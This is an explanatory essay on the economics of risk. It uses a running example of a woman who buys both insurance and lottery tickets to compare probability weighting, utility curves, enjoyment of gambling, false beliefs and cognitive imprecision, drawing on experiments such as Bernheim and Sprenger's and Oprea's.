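The trouble comes partly from the shape of the weighting curve near zero. As a probability shrinks, its weight shrinks more slowly, so the ratio of weight to probability grows without limit. Whatever percentage a premium adds to the expected payout, the policy becomes attractive if the loss is rare enough. *Insurance and Probability Weighting Functions* (al-Nowaihi and Dhami, 2009) shows that, under standard weighting functions, people would insure fully against sufficiently rare losses even at unfair prices, which is contrary to the evidence.

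They also point out that weighting brings back the paradox of Bernoulli's coin game. Each further toss doubles the prize, which multiplies its value by 2^0.88, or about 1.84. It also halves the chance, which multiplies the weight by about 0.66 once the chance is small. Each prize therefore contributes about 20% more than the one before, so Ruth should pay any price to play.

They fix this with a weighting curve that still overweights small probabilities but falls steeply for the very smallest, so that people in effect ignore the rarest events. Ruth would insure against a 1% chance of loss but not against a one-in-a-million chance. The coin game would again have a finite value, because its enormous but very unlikely prizes would hardly count.

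But people do buy tickets for jackpots with odds worse than one in a hundred million. If they ignored every event that rare, the jackpot would be worth nothing to them. One possible explanation is that people ignore rare losses but not rare gains, perhaps because lotteries advertise their jackpots. That is plausible, but then the weight people give an event depends on what brings it to mind as well as on its probability. We could not then use the curve for how a person weights rare prizes to predict which disasters she would insure against.

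### Does the ranking matter?

Ruth's gambles have at most one gain and one loss, so it makes no difference in her case whether weights depend on ranking. Rank dependence does matter for lotteries with several prizes and for home insurance, which covers losses of many sizes. Economists mostly estimated the weighting curve from gambles with two outcomes and assumed rank dependence without testing it.

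Bernheim and Sprenger (2020), in *On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory*, tested the theory using gambles with three prizes. Suppose a gamble pays $30 with a 40% chance, $24 with a 30% chance and $18 with a 30% chance. An experimenter raises the $24 prize to $29 and asks how far the $18 prize could fall before the person prefers the original gamble. Someone who cares only about expected value will accept a fall of up to $5, but someone who gives the middle prize less weight than the lowest will accept only a smaller fall.

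The experimenter then changes the $30 to $23 and asks again. Both versions of the gamble include a 40% chance of this prize, so under expected utility, or the 1979 version of prospect theory, the answer should stay the same. Under cumulative prospect theory it should change, because $24 is now the best prize. With the 1992 formula, its weight rises from about 0.16 to about 0.32, while the weight on $18 does not change. The person should therefore accept a much larger fall.

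Bernheim and Sprenger recruited 153 people from a Stanford subject pool and left out ten who gave inconsistent answers, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Direct Tests of Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2019). They used six main values for the first prize, three above $24 and three below it, and three sets of probabilities. With the probabilities in the example, people accepted an average fall of $4.34 when $24 was the second-best prize and $4.32 when it was the best.

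Across all the probabilities, the change in ranking altered the answers by at most 3% in either direction. The usual calibration of cumulative prospect theory implied changes of 22% to 46%. The estimates ruled out a change in the weights of more than 7% at the 95% confidence level.

In choices between a two-outcome gamble and a sure sum, these people overweighted small chances and underweighted large ones in the usual way, so they were not simply using the true probabilities. Their answers about the three-outcome gambles also changed with the probabilities in a way that implied a curved weighting function. However, their weights seem not to have depended on rank.

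In a critique published the same year, Mohammed Abdellaoui and colleagues objected that the procedure might have hidden the effect. The stakes were small, and people may not have understood the gambles or may have tired of the long series of choices. The test also left out cases in which the changing prize became the worst one. People may also have noticed that both options offered the same 40% chance of $30 and ignored it, in which case the rank of that prize could not affect their answers.

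Bernheim, Royer and Sprenger (2022), in *Robustness of Rank Independence in Risky Choice*, answered with seven new versions of the experiment, involving about 700 participants in all. Participants saw the gambles as pictures and drew from each one 18 times to get a sense of the odds. Most versions replaced hundreds of small choices with nine decisions. Some multiplied the prizes by four or sixteen, though the largest prizes were hypothetical. Extra questions took $1 off the shared prize in one of the two options, so that participants could not ignore that prize as identical in both.

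Across all seven versions combined, the ranking changed the answers by at most about 3%, though individual versions varied more. In the original test, the largest change between the two rankings was about 15%, in the opposite direction to the one cumulative prospect theory implies. In the extended test, which made the changing prize the worst, the answer in one version with hypothetical stakes changed by nearly a fifth in the direction the theory implies, but the 1992 weights imply that it should have roughly tripled.

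The objections about confusion, fatigue and low stakes were never very strong, because these problems should also have blurred the ordinary effects of probability weighting. The new results make the objection about crossing out shared prizes hard to defend too. But it would be premature to return to the 1979 model. Bernheim and Sprenger also split one prize into two slightly different ones with half the chance each, as in the example of Ruth's altered ticket. Separate weights imply that the split should make a gamble more attractive, while ranked weights imply that it should make almost no difference if the two prizes are nearly equal. People valued the split gamble distinctly less, perhaps because they prefer gambles with fewer outcomes to think about.

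Older data can't show whether the weight people give to a chance depends on how its outcome ranks among the others. Bernheim and Sprenger found that Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 results can look rank-dependent or not, depending on the shape we assume for the utility curve.

### Knowing the odds and weighting them

A false belief about the odds can produce the same purchases as probability weighting. Suppose Ruth's neighbour Omar values gains and losses as she does but weights each outcome by the probability he believes it has. He wrongly believes that the ticket has a 1.4% chance of winning, so he would pay almost exactly what Ruth would. If the shop puts up a sign with the true odds, Omar will stop buying tickets, but Ruth has no reason to stop because she already knows the odds.

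The students in Tversky and Kahneman's study saw the probabilities on a computer screen, usually with the gamble's expected value, so ignorance of the odds is a poor explanation of their choices. Outside the laboratory, people seldom know their chance of a fire or a flood, and many lottery players have never looked up the odds.

A person can also misjudge a chance and then overweight it. If Ruth believed her ticket had a 0.3% chance of winning, the 1992 formula would turn that into a weight of about 0.028. An economist who assumed she knew the true chance, 0.001, would wrongly attribute the whole gap between 0.001 and 0.028 to weighting. Weights estimated from lottery sales can be wrong for the same reason.

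People may neglect rare disasters for either of the same two reasons. A family that believes its street can't flood may buy insurance after seeing a map of past floods, but a family that already knows the risk and gives it no weight would learn nothing from the map.

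## Can the pleasure of playing and the comfort of cover explain both purchases?

Ruth could know the odds, weigh them correctly, and still buy the ticket because she enjoys having it. She might also insure partly because she sleeps better when she is covered. In 1993 the economist John Conlisk modelled the gambling half of this idea. He assumed that an ordinary risk-averse person also gets a tiny utility of gambling from the bet itself, whether or not she wins.

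### Why a tiny pleasure is enough

A concave utility curve does very little to discourage small bets. Suppose Ruth has $10,000 and a logarithmic utility curve, and someone offers her a fair coin toss. Taking the bet would be as bad for her as losing the following sums for certain.

| Amount she could win or lose | Cost of the risk to her |
|---|---|
| $1 | 1/200 of a cent |
| $10 | half a cent |
| $100 | 50 cents |
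| $1,000 | $50 |

Each time the stake grows tenfold, the cost of the risk grows about a hundredfold. If every bet gives Ruth $1.10 worth of fun, whatever its size, she will accept fair tosses for up to about $148 and refuse larger ones.

The same $1.10 of fun is enough to make her buy the lottery ticket, which would otherwise leave her about $1.05 worse off. She would still insure her house, even if leaving it uninsured were as exciting as a lottery ticket, because on the logarithmic curve cover is worth $69 to her and costs $60.

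Large jackpots are no harder to explain. Ruth can't lose more than the price of her ticket, so if she gets $2 worth of fun from playing, she will buy almost any $2 ticket, however long the odds.

Markowitz had already noticed a problem with this kind of explanation in 1952. If the fun is the same whatever the stake, people should bet as little as possible. Millionaires should play poker for pennies, and nobody should buy a second ticket in the same draw. The obvious fix is to let the fun grow with the stake, but more slowly than the disutility of the risk. *The Utility of Gambling Reconsidered* (Diecidue, Schmidt and Wakker, 2004) describes Conlisk's version, in which the pleasure depends on the gamble but is always small, so it can change choices about small sums but not large ones.

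They also point out that his model can't explain the Allais choices, in which people seem especially fond of certainty. An added pleasure in gambling would make certainty less attractive. It also makes Rabin's problem worse, because it gives Ruth another reason to accept the $100-or-$110 toss that many people refuse. To explain caution about small sums, we would need to add some displeasure in bearing risk.

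### Hope before the draw and worry before the fire

Some of the pleasure of gambling comes from playing, such as picking numbers or watching a roulette wheel. Some comes from the anticipation between buying a ticket and learning the result. People also feel peace of mind while they wait, but they get it by giving up a risk.

Caplin and Leahy (2001), in *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings*, extended expected utility to cover such feelings. In outline, a person's satisfaction today depends partly on how she feels about what may happen later, and those feelings depend on how likely each outcome is. She chooses whatever gives her the best combination of feelings now and outcomes later.

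A made-up formula shows how this could lead Ruth to make both purchases. Suppose she values every dollar equally, so neither purchase appeals to her on money alone. While she waits, a chance *p* of gaining or losing *x* dollars gives her hope or worry worth 0.05 × √*p* × *x* dollars.

- The ticket loses her $1 on average but gives her about $1.58 worth of hope. She buys it.
- Going uninsured costs her $50 on average and $25 in worry. That is worse than paying $60, so she insures.

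The square root is essential because it makes a small chance produce feeling far out of proportion to its probability. If hope were proportional to the probability, the ticket would give her only about 5 cents' worth.

Someone who feels nothing while she waits, but gives each chance a weight of *p* + 0.05√*p*, would make the same choices. To tell the two apart, we have to change the wait. If the shop drew the winner on the spot, Ruth would have no time to hope and would keep her $2, while someone who overweights small chances would still buy a ticket.

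Caplin and Leahy show that anticipation can also make people inconsistent over time. Suppose a colleague offers Ruth $1.50 for her ticket just before Saturday's draw. She has already enjoyed her week of hope and the ticket is now worth $1 to her, so she should sell. But on Monday she wanted to keep it until the draw, because planning to sell it would have left her with nothing to hope for all week.

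Peace of mind matters most in explaining the low deductibles that a smooth utility curve couldn't account for. For Ruth to halve her deductible, peace of mind would have to be worth about $33 a year to her, the part of the price that the logarithmic curve leaves unexplained. Someone who dreads a sudden bill might pay that much, but we can't tell from her purchase whether Ruth does dread one.

### An explanation that fits everything

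If any act can have its own utility, we can rationalise any choice. Diecidue and colleagues show this with a formula in which a person prefers a sure sum to a gamble if the sum's utility is at least the gamble's expected utility minus a "cost of gambling", which may be negative if she likes to gamble. If the cost can differ for every pair of options, we can always set it so that the formula predicts whatever she chose.

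The formula can fit even circular preferences. Suppose Ruth prefers $6 to $5, prefers $5 to a certain gamble, and prefers that gamble to $6. The formula fits her choices if she hates gambling when the alternative is $5 and loves it when the alternative is $6. A machine that can attach a reward to any action can likewise fit any behaviour by rewarding whatever the person did. Tversky complained in 1967 that the approach "does not yield testable predictions". Mosteller and Nogee, who ran the poker-dice experiment, preferred not to discuss the utility of gambling until somebody found a way to test arguments about it.

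The reply is to restrict the added utility before looking at the choices. *A Simple Model for the Utility of Gambling* (Fishburn, 1980) derives a restricted version from axioms. Diecidue and colleagues generalise it by letting people value a sum differently when it is certain than when it is one possible result of a gamble. In their model, people still maximise expected utility when choosing between gambles.

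This model can be tested, and it implies that researchers should measure a utility curve by asking people to choose only between gambles. When Ruth said that $7,071 for certain was as good as an even chance of $5,000 or $10,000, she was comparing a sure sum with a gamble. She might value every dollar equally but be willing to give up $429 to avoid uncertainty. If both options are gambles, any such feeling applies to both and can't distort the curve.

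But the restricted model can predict that people will choose a plainly worse option, which violates stochastic dominance. Suppose Ruth can have $100 for certain, or a gamble that pays $99 with a tiny probability and $100 otherwise. If gambling itself gives her any fixed pleasure, she will choose the gamble once the probability of getting only $99 is small enough. If she has a fixed dislike of gambling instead, she will turn down a gamble that pays $101 with a small enough probability and $100 otherwise, and take the certain $100. Diecidue and colleagues prove that the model avoids such violations only if the added utility is zero, and they extend this result to most rivals of expected utility, including prospect theory.

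They consider such behaviour possible. Some roulette players bet the same amount on odd and on even on the same spin. These players break even unless the ball lands on zero, when they lose both bets. With $5 on each, they lose 27 cents on average and can never come out ahead, so a player who values the enjoyment of the spin at 27 cents or more will make the bets. This looks like a violation of dominance only if we leave the enjoyment out of the list of outcomes.

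The explanation is easier to test if it specifies what Ruth enjoys about playing. If she buys a ticket to enjoy the wait for the draw, she should prefer to buy it early. If she buys it for the suspense, she should prefer one ticket in each of five draws to five tickets in one draw. And if her pleasure doesn't depend on the size of the prize, doubling the prize and halving the chance shouldn't make the ticket more attractive to her, whereas the 1992 weights imply that it should.

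Peace of mind, too, can explain why people buy insurance only if we can measure their worry without looking at what they bought. The laboratory subjects who insured against likely small losses and neglected rare large ones may have worried only about the likely losses. If they had done the opposite, we could have said that they worried about disasters.

### Do tickets replace other entertainment?

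State lotteries advertise themselves as fun, which suggests a harmless reason why poor people might buy more tickets: they can't afford better entertainment. Blalock, Just and Simon (2004), in *Hitting the Jackpot or Hitting the Skids*, compared this explanation with desperation, the idea that people in hardship buy tickets because they see few other ways out. They used yearly lottery sales from 39 American states between 1990 and 2002. They reasoned that if poor people were simply switching to cheap entertainment, cinema sales should rise with poverty too.

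Lottery sales rose by about $2.30 per person for each percentage-point increase in the poverty rate, while cinema sales hardly changed. This seriously weakens the idea that people buy lottery tickets as cheap entertainment, though a cinema seat costs several times as much as a lottery ticket and may not be cheap enough to count as the same sort of entertainment.

It counts much less against anticipation as an explanation. Someone who has just fallen into poverty may get more out of imagining a different life than someone who is comfortable. She may also have reached a convex stretch of her utility curve, or she may overestimate her chances. Any of these would make sales rise with poverty.

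The desperation explanation has a problem too. With poverty held constant, lottery sales were about $7 per person lower for each additional percentage point of unemployment. Blalock and colleagues suggest that people turn to the lottery only when a setback pushes them below the poverty line. That may be right, but their data are state totals, which don't show who became poor or who bought tickets.

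Household budgets are more revealing. Melissa Kearney found in *State Lotteries and Consumer Behavior* that households cut their non-gambling spending by an average of $46 a month when their state introduced a lottery. Low-income households spent less on food, rent and other bills, so they were not just switching from other entertainment. They cut their non-gambling spending by 2.5% on average, and by 3.1% where the lottery included instant games, which leave almost no time for anticipation. Demand also rose with a game's expected value, so buyers were not paying only for the fun of playing.

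The games people choose also offer evidence about why they play. Weinbach and Paul (2008), in *Running the Numbers on Lotteries and the Poor*, found that lottery sales rose in the weeks when the government paid out benefits, but only for games with relatively good odds and small jackpots. If people were buying tickets in the hope of escaping poverty, sales should have risen for the games with big jackpots. The pattern fits better with people enjoying frequent small wins or needing a few hundred dollars.

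### Savings accounts that pay prizes

A prize-linked savings account pays some or all of its interest as lottery prizes. The saver keeps her deposit whatever happens, so she gives up only some interest to enter the draw. Such an account ought to be very attractive to the kind of person Conlisk describes, who has a small taste for gambling and an ordinary dislike of risk.

In 2012 some credit unions in Nebraska began to offer such accounts, with monthly draws and a grand prize of $25,000. Cookson (2018), in *When saving is gambling*, compared casino cash withdrawals by people in counties with the accounts to withdrawals by people elsewhere. Gambling fell by at least 3% more where the accounts were available, and people cut back most on low-frills gambling. An earlier draft, *When Saving is Gambling* (2015), reports that people in those counties made fewer withdrawals at casinos within 120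 miles but not at more distant ones, and that the fall was larger late in the month, close to the savings draw. The draft put the overall fall at about half, so its details deserve some caution.

These results suggest that the accounts replaced the gamble itself, while people who travelled for a casino holiday kept travelling. The timing fits an explanation based on anticipation particularly well. But fewer than 1% of eligible members had opened an account by the end of 2012, so account holders could have produced a 3% fall by themselves only if they were heavy gamblers.

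People may also have bet less because they had found a better way to save. Bettors in Kampala who received help with saving bet less, and *Gambling, Saving, and Lumpy Liquidity Needs* (Herskowitz, 2021) also shows that the payouts they aimed for were linked to purchases they were planning. This is less likely to be the full explanation in Nebraska, where credit union members could already save without a lottery.

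A South African bank offered a similar account and awarded the prizes at random. *Can Gambling Increase Savings?* uses this randomness to show that prize-linked saving replaced lottery gambling but accompanied an increase in ordinary saving. A 2017 draft by Cole, Iverson and Tufano adds that demand for the account rose by 11.6% at the winner's branch after a large win. The win did not change the odds for the winner's neighbours or the value of the prize to them, so utility curvature can't explain the increase. They may have found it easier to daydream about winning, given the small chance more weight, come to overestimate it, or learned that the bank did pay.

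The largest of these tests is a randomised trial in Mexico, reported in *Using Lotteries to Attract Deposits* (Gertler, Higgins and colleagues, 2023). For two months, 40 of a bank's 110 participating branches offered lottery tickets for new savings. Those branches opened over a third more accounts than the others, and the difference disappeared as soon as customers could no longer earn tickets.

The prizes raised the average return on savings from about 0.2% to 1.4% a year, so some savers may have wanted the extra money rather than the gamble. A third group of branches paying a guaranteed 1.4% would have settled this, but nobody could know the average return until customers had decided how much to save. In two earlier trials by other researchers, larger increases in ordinary interest had no significant effect on account openings, so the gamble is the more likely attraction.

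It is still unclear why people liked the gamble. Nearly all the prizes were worth $31 and the largest was worth $777, too little to move anyone into a new social class, though $777 could pay for something that a family can't buy in instalments. Gertler and colleagues list such a purchase as a possible motive, along with overweighting the chance of winning, optimism and the pleasure of dreaming about a win. Any of these could have brought customers to the bank.

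## Are the purchases mistakes?

If Ruth understood her purchases better, she might no longer want one or both of them. She could have the odds wrong, reason badly from the right odds, choose partly at random, or give in to an impulse she had meant to resist. Some of these errors explain the ticket much better than the policy.

### Four ways to go wrong

A false belief about the odds can explain why Ruth buys the ticket. On the logarithmic curve, she insures without error, and she would also buy the ticket if she thought its chance of winning was 1 in 470 instead of 1 in 1,000. But ordinary optimism won't produce both purchases. An optimist overestimates her chance of winning and underestimates her chance of a loss, and on the same curve Ruth would turn down the policy if she thought the chance of a loss was 0.8% instead of 1%. If she values every dollar equally, false beliefs explain both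 purchases only if she overestimates the chances of rare events, both good and bad.

Ruth may instead know both probabilities and fail to use them. If she compares only $2 with $1,000 and $60 with $5,000, both offers look like bargains. She would hardly react if the lottery halved her chance of winning, or if new wiring in her house made a fire much less likely. A sign with the true odds wouldn't help her, though a label showing that the average ticket pays back $1 might.

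If her purchases are random errors, she should be inconsistent. A ticket costs her only about $1 on average, so she may buy one now and then without much thought. She should also sometimes fail to insure when insuring is the better choice. Random error doesn't explain buying a ticket every week well, but it can explain years of premiums if she bought a policy by mistake and it renews automatically.

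Weak self-control can explain why someone buys lottery tickets, but not why she also buys insurance. Suppose Ruth decides at home to stop buying tickets and then buys one at the till. The same weakness should make her put off buying insurance, because the premium is due now and the benefit may never come. If weak self-control does explain the ticket, she should also welcome a way to stop herself, such as a shop that agreed not to sell her tickets.

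### How a small chance comes to look larger

One theory explains why people might overestimate small chances of both kinds, even when they have just read the correct figures. Khaw, Li and Woodford (2021), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, propose that people judge gambles with the same rough sense of quantity that they use to estimate the number of dots in a picture. Applied to Ruth's ticket, with made-up numbers, the theory works like this:

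1. The ticket has a 1-in-1,000 chance of winning. Ruth can repeat that figure, but she judges the ticket by a rough sense of how likely it is to win, which varies from one occasion to the next.
2. She has also learned what chances are usually like. Suppose the typical one is 50%.
3. Because her sense of the chance is unreliable, she compromises between it and the typical chance. If her errors are half as large as the usual spread of chances, the best compromise gives 80% of the weight to her own sense and 20% to the typical chance.
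4. The theory measures chances by the logarithm of the odds. On that scale, 50% is 0 and 0.1% is about −6.9. The compromise is about −5.5, which corresponds to a chance of 0.4%.

The same steps turn 1% into about 2.5% and 99% into about 97.5%. If Ruth values every dollar equally, she would pay up to $123 for the insurance and nearly $4 for the ticket.

When the noise and the spread of chances are both small, the general formula is

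*w*(*p*) = *αp*^*β* / ((1 − *p*)^*β* + *αp*^*β*),

where *β* is the weight she gives her own sense (0.8 here) and *α* depends on the typical chance (it is 1 when that chance is 50%). Economists were already using this formula to estimate prospect theory. A single set of average choices therefore can't show whether someone likes to give small chances extra weight or just perceives them imprecisely.

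Ruth's method is reasonable because leaning towards the typical chance makes her estimates more accurate on average across all the chances she meets. It misleads her about lottery tickets because their odds are so far from typical.

The experiment in the 2021 paper kept the probability the same throughout and tested only whether people perceive sums of money imprecisely. Twenty people repeatedly chose between a gamble and a certain sum. Those whose choices were more random also tended to be more averse to risk, as the theory predicts. We would have no reason to expect this link if people had stable preferences and only made random errors in reporting them. Khaw and colleagues also describe a replication by other researchers, in which people who were worse at comparing numbers of dots made more random and more cautious choices about money.

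*Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2022) reports a later experiment that varied the probability, the size of the payoff and whether it was a gain or a loss. Medium-sized payoffs produced the pattern that Tversky and Kahneman had found. As the stakes rose, people became more cautious about gains and less cautious about losses, much as Markowitz had suggested. A model with separate noise in payoffs, probabilities and responses fitted these results much better than one in which people worked from exact figures and were imprecise only about the expected value.

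Imprecision about money can offset the effect of imprecision about probability. Suppose the typical loss Ruth deals with is $100, and she gives that amount one-fifth of the weight when she thinks about losing $5,000. The loss then feels like about $2,300. At a perceived chance of 2.5%, avoiding it is worth about $56 to her, so she turns down the policy at $60. This could help explain why people neglect rare disasters, but it also means we can't use the theory to predict whether she will insure unless we know how imprecise she is about each quantity.

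One way to distinguish this kind of imprecision from a fixed taste for small chances is to change the odds a person is used to. If Ruth spent some time among unusually low probabilities, her idea of a typical chance should fall, and she should overestimate small chances less. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (Tong, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect when people estimated proportions of dots. When the proportions clustered around two values, people's expectations adapted to the clusters, though people remained most sensitive to differences near 0% and 100%. The same general model also fitted data on lottery prices and risky choices well. But the adaptation was in judgements about dots, and the evidence would be stronger if people who saw different odds for a while then valued the same lottery ticket differently.

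### Valuing boxes with no risk

The economist Ryan Oprea asked in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (2024) whether people would make the same choices if he removed the risk. He had participants value sets of 100 boxes. In one set, ten boxes held $25 each and the other ninety were empty. In the lottery version, participants received the contents of one randomly chosen box. In the other version, which Oprea calls a deterministic mirror, they received the average of all 100 boxes, $2.50 for certain.

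The two versions looked almost the same and required much the same arithmetic. But the mirror involves no risk, so nobody has a good reason to value it at anything other than $2.50. Probability weighting, enjoyment of suspense and the shape of a person's utility curve can't justify a different value.

In the main experiment, 184 people recruited online valued 12 lotteries and their 12 mirrors. Most of the lotteries involved gaining or losing $25 with a probability between 10% and 90%. On average, people overvalued the 10% mirror and undervalued the 90% mirror, and they made the corresponding errors with losses. This pattern was 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries, and loss aversion was about 80% as strong.

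The same people tended to show the pattern in both lotteries and mirrors, with a correlation of 0.62. Only 14% showed it in lotteries but not in mirrors. Three-quarters said they had used the same or a similar strategy for both.

Oprea suggests that many people avoid the effort of working out how to value the boxes and make a rough guess instead. Hard arithmetic doesn't seem to be the cause, since the results hardly changed when he used four boxes instead of 100. The pattern was weaker in both versions among university students offered five times the incentives, and it was 82% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries.

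If this explanation is right, much of what economists have called probability weighting is a mistake. But the smallest probability in the experiment was 10%, so the results give little direct evidence about Ruth's 1% loss or 0.1% prize.

### Were the participants confused?

The psychologist Uri Simonsohn soon raised objections on the research blog Data Colada, based on a reanalysis of the data with Daniel Banki, Robert Walatka and George Wu. Three-quarters of participants had got at least one comprehension question wrong. Among the rest, the median person valued the mirrors correctly and valued the lotteries as prospect theory predicts.

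Many participants also gave answers that made no sense, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 more than a 90% chance of the same amount. About 21% did this, compared with about 3% in earlier studies. Even among those who got every comprehension question right, 12.4% did.

Careless answers can look like probability weighting. Suppose a fifth of people pick a value at random between $0 and $25, and everyone else answers correctly. The average value will be $4.50 instead of $2.50 for the 10% mirror and $20.50 instead of $22.50 for the 90% mirror, but the medians won't change.

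Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, objected that the median hides errors by a large minority. Among people who made no comprehension errors, average values still showed the pattern in every mirror task, and their errors in mirrors still predicted their choices in lotteries. About 75% of their departures from expected value were in the direction prospect theory predicts.

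That last figure does not rule out carelessness. If people picked values at random between $0 and $25, 90% of their answers would be too high for the 10% mirror, and 75% would be too high for the 25% mirror. At the other end of the scale, their answers would be too low just as often.

Oprea's better reply is that the comprehension questions were there to teach people the rules, and participants had to correct each wrong answer before moving on. The share who got a mirror question wrong fell by more than half during the training. People who made more training errors also showed a stronger pattern in both the mirrors and the lotteries. If people had merely mistaken mirrors for lotteries, those who made more errors should have shown a stronger pattern only in the mirrors.

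This is good evidence that the problem was not simply confusion about which rule applied. It helps less in deciding whether people used a systematic shortcut or just didn't try very hard, because either would affect mirrors and lotteries alike.

Direct choices between two options avoid the problem with random answers, because random answers would push the results towards an even split. In an experiment by Wu that Data Colada describes, people took more risks with unlikely gains than with likely ones when choosing among lotteries, but their choices among mirrors showed no such difference. Even with lotteries, only half chose a gamble with a 10% chance of winning over its expected value. Oprea cites a study by Ferdinand Vieider in which direct choices over mirrors and lotteries were nearly identical, so direct choices have not settled the matter either.

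Oprea has shown that people can produce the pattern without any risk. But the 97% figure is a poor guide to how much of the probability weighting in earlier studies was error, because his participants gave incoherent answers far more often than people in those studies. The median person who passed the comprehension test treated mirrors correctly but not lotteries, so risk itself probably has some effect, though it may only make the same problem harder to think about. Oprea accepts that lotteries and mirrors can differ in this way and says he never claimed they were the same.

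### Insurance that never pays off

Some purchases are mistakes on almost any view of risk. Suppose two health plans are identical except that one has a $1,000 annual deductible and the other has a $500 deductible but costs $600 more a year. The second plan saves Ruth at most $500 on the deductible, so it leaves her $100 to $600 worse off, depending on her medical bills. Economists call the second plan dominated, because she does worse with it whatever happens.

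A dominated health plan costs the buyer more in total than another available plan, however much care she needs. If only her total spending matters, no false belief about her health, utility curve or probability weights could justify choosing it. Yet in 2017 Saurabh Bhargava, George Loewenstein and Justin Sydnor found that most employees at a large American firm had chosen dominated plans. Their extra spending was about 24% of their plans' premiums. Low earners were particularly likely to choose dominated plans.

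Someone short of cash might reasonably choose such a plan because her employer would take the extra premium from her pay in small amounts. Peace of mind could also be worth $100 to her. But follow-up experiments with hypothetical plans suggested that most people didn't understand how the plans worked. A long and complicated menu wasn't the main reason.

This makes it unsafe to infer how much people dislike risk from the deductibles they choose. It doesn't show that the home-insurance customers in Sydnor's earlier study were also mistaken, since their extra cover could save them money if they made a claim. A lottery ticket isn't dominated either, because it might win.

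### Mistaken by what standard?

The argument over Oprea's experiment is partly about the word "preference". He uses it for the ranking of options that reflects a person's welfare, so a choice that departs from this ranking is a mistake. Economists more often use it for whatever ranking a person's choices reveal, sensible or not. In *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, Wakker (2025) argues that many readers missed this difference and wrongly concluded that Oprea had refuted prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky themselves wrote in 1979 that the behaviour they described must have "normatively unacceptable consequences". On Wakker's view, prospect theory is supported as a description of behaviour if people make the same errors with and without risk.

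The right answer is obvious for mirrors, because everyone prefers more money to less, but much less obvious for lottery tickets. One possible standard is what a person would choose if she were well informed and had thought carefully. Another is whether her choices are consistent, so that she never picks a dominated option or prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A stricter standard is expected utility, which also requires her to obey the independence axiom.

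Ruth's neighbour Omar has the odds wrong. His choices are consistent and maximise expected utility given his beliefs, but buying his ticket is a mistake by the standard of informed judgement.

Suppose Ruth, by contrast, knows the odds, sees the calculation and still wants to give small chances extra weight. She is not making a mistake by the standard of informed judgement. If her weights depend on how the outcomes rank, she can also avoid circular preferences and dominated choices. She fails only the test of expected utility, which matters only if she has good reason to accept the independence axiom. An adviser who thinks she does will tell her to stop buying tickets, while one who defers to her considered judgement will not.

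Even Ruth's considered judgement may not give a single answer. She may sincerely want to stop buying tickets when she is at home, and just as sincerely want one when she is at the till. Her decision may also depend on whether someone shows her the expected payout or reminds her how much she enjoys the wait. Researchers can show people their conflicting choices and let them revise, but treating the revised choice as the true preference assumes that the revision was an improvement.

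## When do rival explanations predict the same choices?

An adviser can't tell whether Ruth is making a mistake without knowing why she buys the insurance and the ticket. At least four explanations fit her purchases, and two of them would still fit equally well no matter how many more policies and tickets of the same kind she bought.

### Four models of two purchases

In the curve model, Ruth uses the true probabilities and her utility curve bends. She counts small sums at face value, but a $5,000 loss as 6,250 and the $1,000 prize as 2,100.

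In the other three models, every dollar counts the same. In the weighting model, she knows the true chances but gives the 1% chance of a loss a weight of 0.0125 and the 0.1% chance of a prize a weight of 0.0021. In the enjoyment model, she uses the true chances but also gets $12 worth of comfort from the policy and $1.20 worth of pleasure from the ticket. In the belief model, she wrongly thinks the chances are 1.25% and 0.21%.

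| Model | Most she would pay for the insurance | Most she would pay for the ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Curve | 1% × 6,250 = $62.50 | 0.1% × 2,100 = $2.10 |
| Weighting | 0.0125 × $5,000 = $62.50 | 0.0021 × $1,000 = $2.10 |
| Enjoyment | 1% × $5,000 + $12 = $62.00 | 0.1% × $1,000 + $1.20 = $2.20 |
| Belief | 1.25% × $5,000 = $62.50 | 0.21% × $1,000 = $2.10 |
| *Price she actually pays* | *$60* | *$2* |

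Every maximum price is above the actual price, so Ruth makes both purchases in all four models. An insurer could distinguish the enjoyment model from the others by charging $62.25, which she would refuse only in that model. But if her comfort were worth $12.50 and her pleasure $1.10, all four models would give the same maximum prices, and there is no reason to assume $12 rather than $12.50.

### Weighting a chance or believing it

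In both the weighting and belief models, Ruth insures if 0.0125 times her loss is more than the premium. If the insurer raises the premium or offers to cover only half the loss, the two models still predict the same choice. Ten years of her renewals at different prices would help an economist estimate the number more precisely, but they wouldn't show whether it is a weight or a belief.

*Distinguishing Probability Weighting from Risk Misperceptions in Field Data* (Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues, 2013) shows that the two models share an equation, whatever the shape of the utility curve, when a single event either happens or doesn't and always makes the person worse off (or always better off). Most studies of risk preferences in real markets use choices like this.

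Observing Ruth's choices at many different probabilities doesn't solve the problem either, because her beliefs can be wrong by a different amount at each one. If an economist worked out the number she uses for every chance from 1% to 20% and plotted the results, the curve could reflect probability weighting, false beliefs or a mixture of the two.

Economists usually choose between these explanations by assumption. They attribute the gap between 0.01 and 0.0125 to probability weighting if they assume that people know the true chances, and to a false belief if they assume that people maximise expected utility. Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Risk Preferences in the Field*, recommend asking people directly what they believe, such as their percentage chance of making a car insurance claim in the next 12 months. People can generally answer such questions, and their answers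 tend to be consistent with one another, but nobody can check whether the answers match their real beliefs.

This approach is sensible for large errors. It would be less useful for Ruth, since hardly anyone answers "1.25%". If she rounded to the nearest whole number, she would say 1% in both models.

### Trading the curve against the weight

The most Ruth would pay for insurance depends on the weight she gives the loss multiplied by how bad the loss would be for her. A maximum premium of $62.50 fits a weight of 0.01 and a loss that counts for 6,250, or a weight of 0.0125 and a loss that counts for 5,000. It also fits a weight of 0.02 if losing $5,000 counts for only 3,125, as it might on a curve that is convex for losses. With one probability and one size of loss, we have one equation and two unknowns.

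A second level of cover can help tell the two models apart. Suppose the insurer offers a policy with a $2,500 deductible, which pays only the second half of the loss. In the weighting model, this policy is worth half as much as full cover, or $31.25. In the curve model, the second half of the loss should hurt more than the first. If the first $2,500 counts for 2,800 and the next $2,500 for 3,450, the policy is worth $34.50. At a price of $33, Ruth would buy it in the curve model but not in the weighting model.

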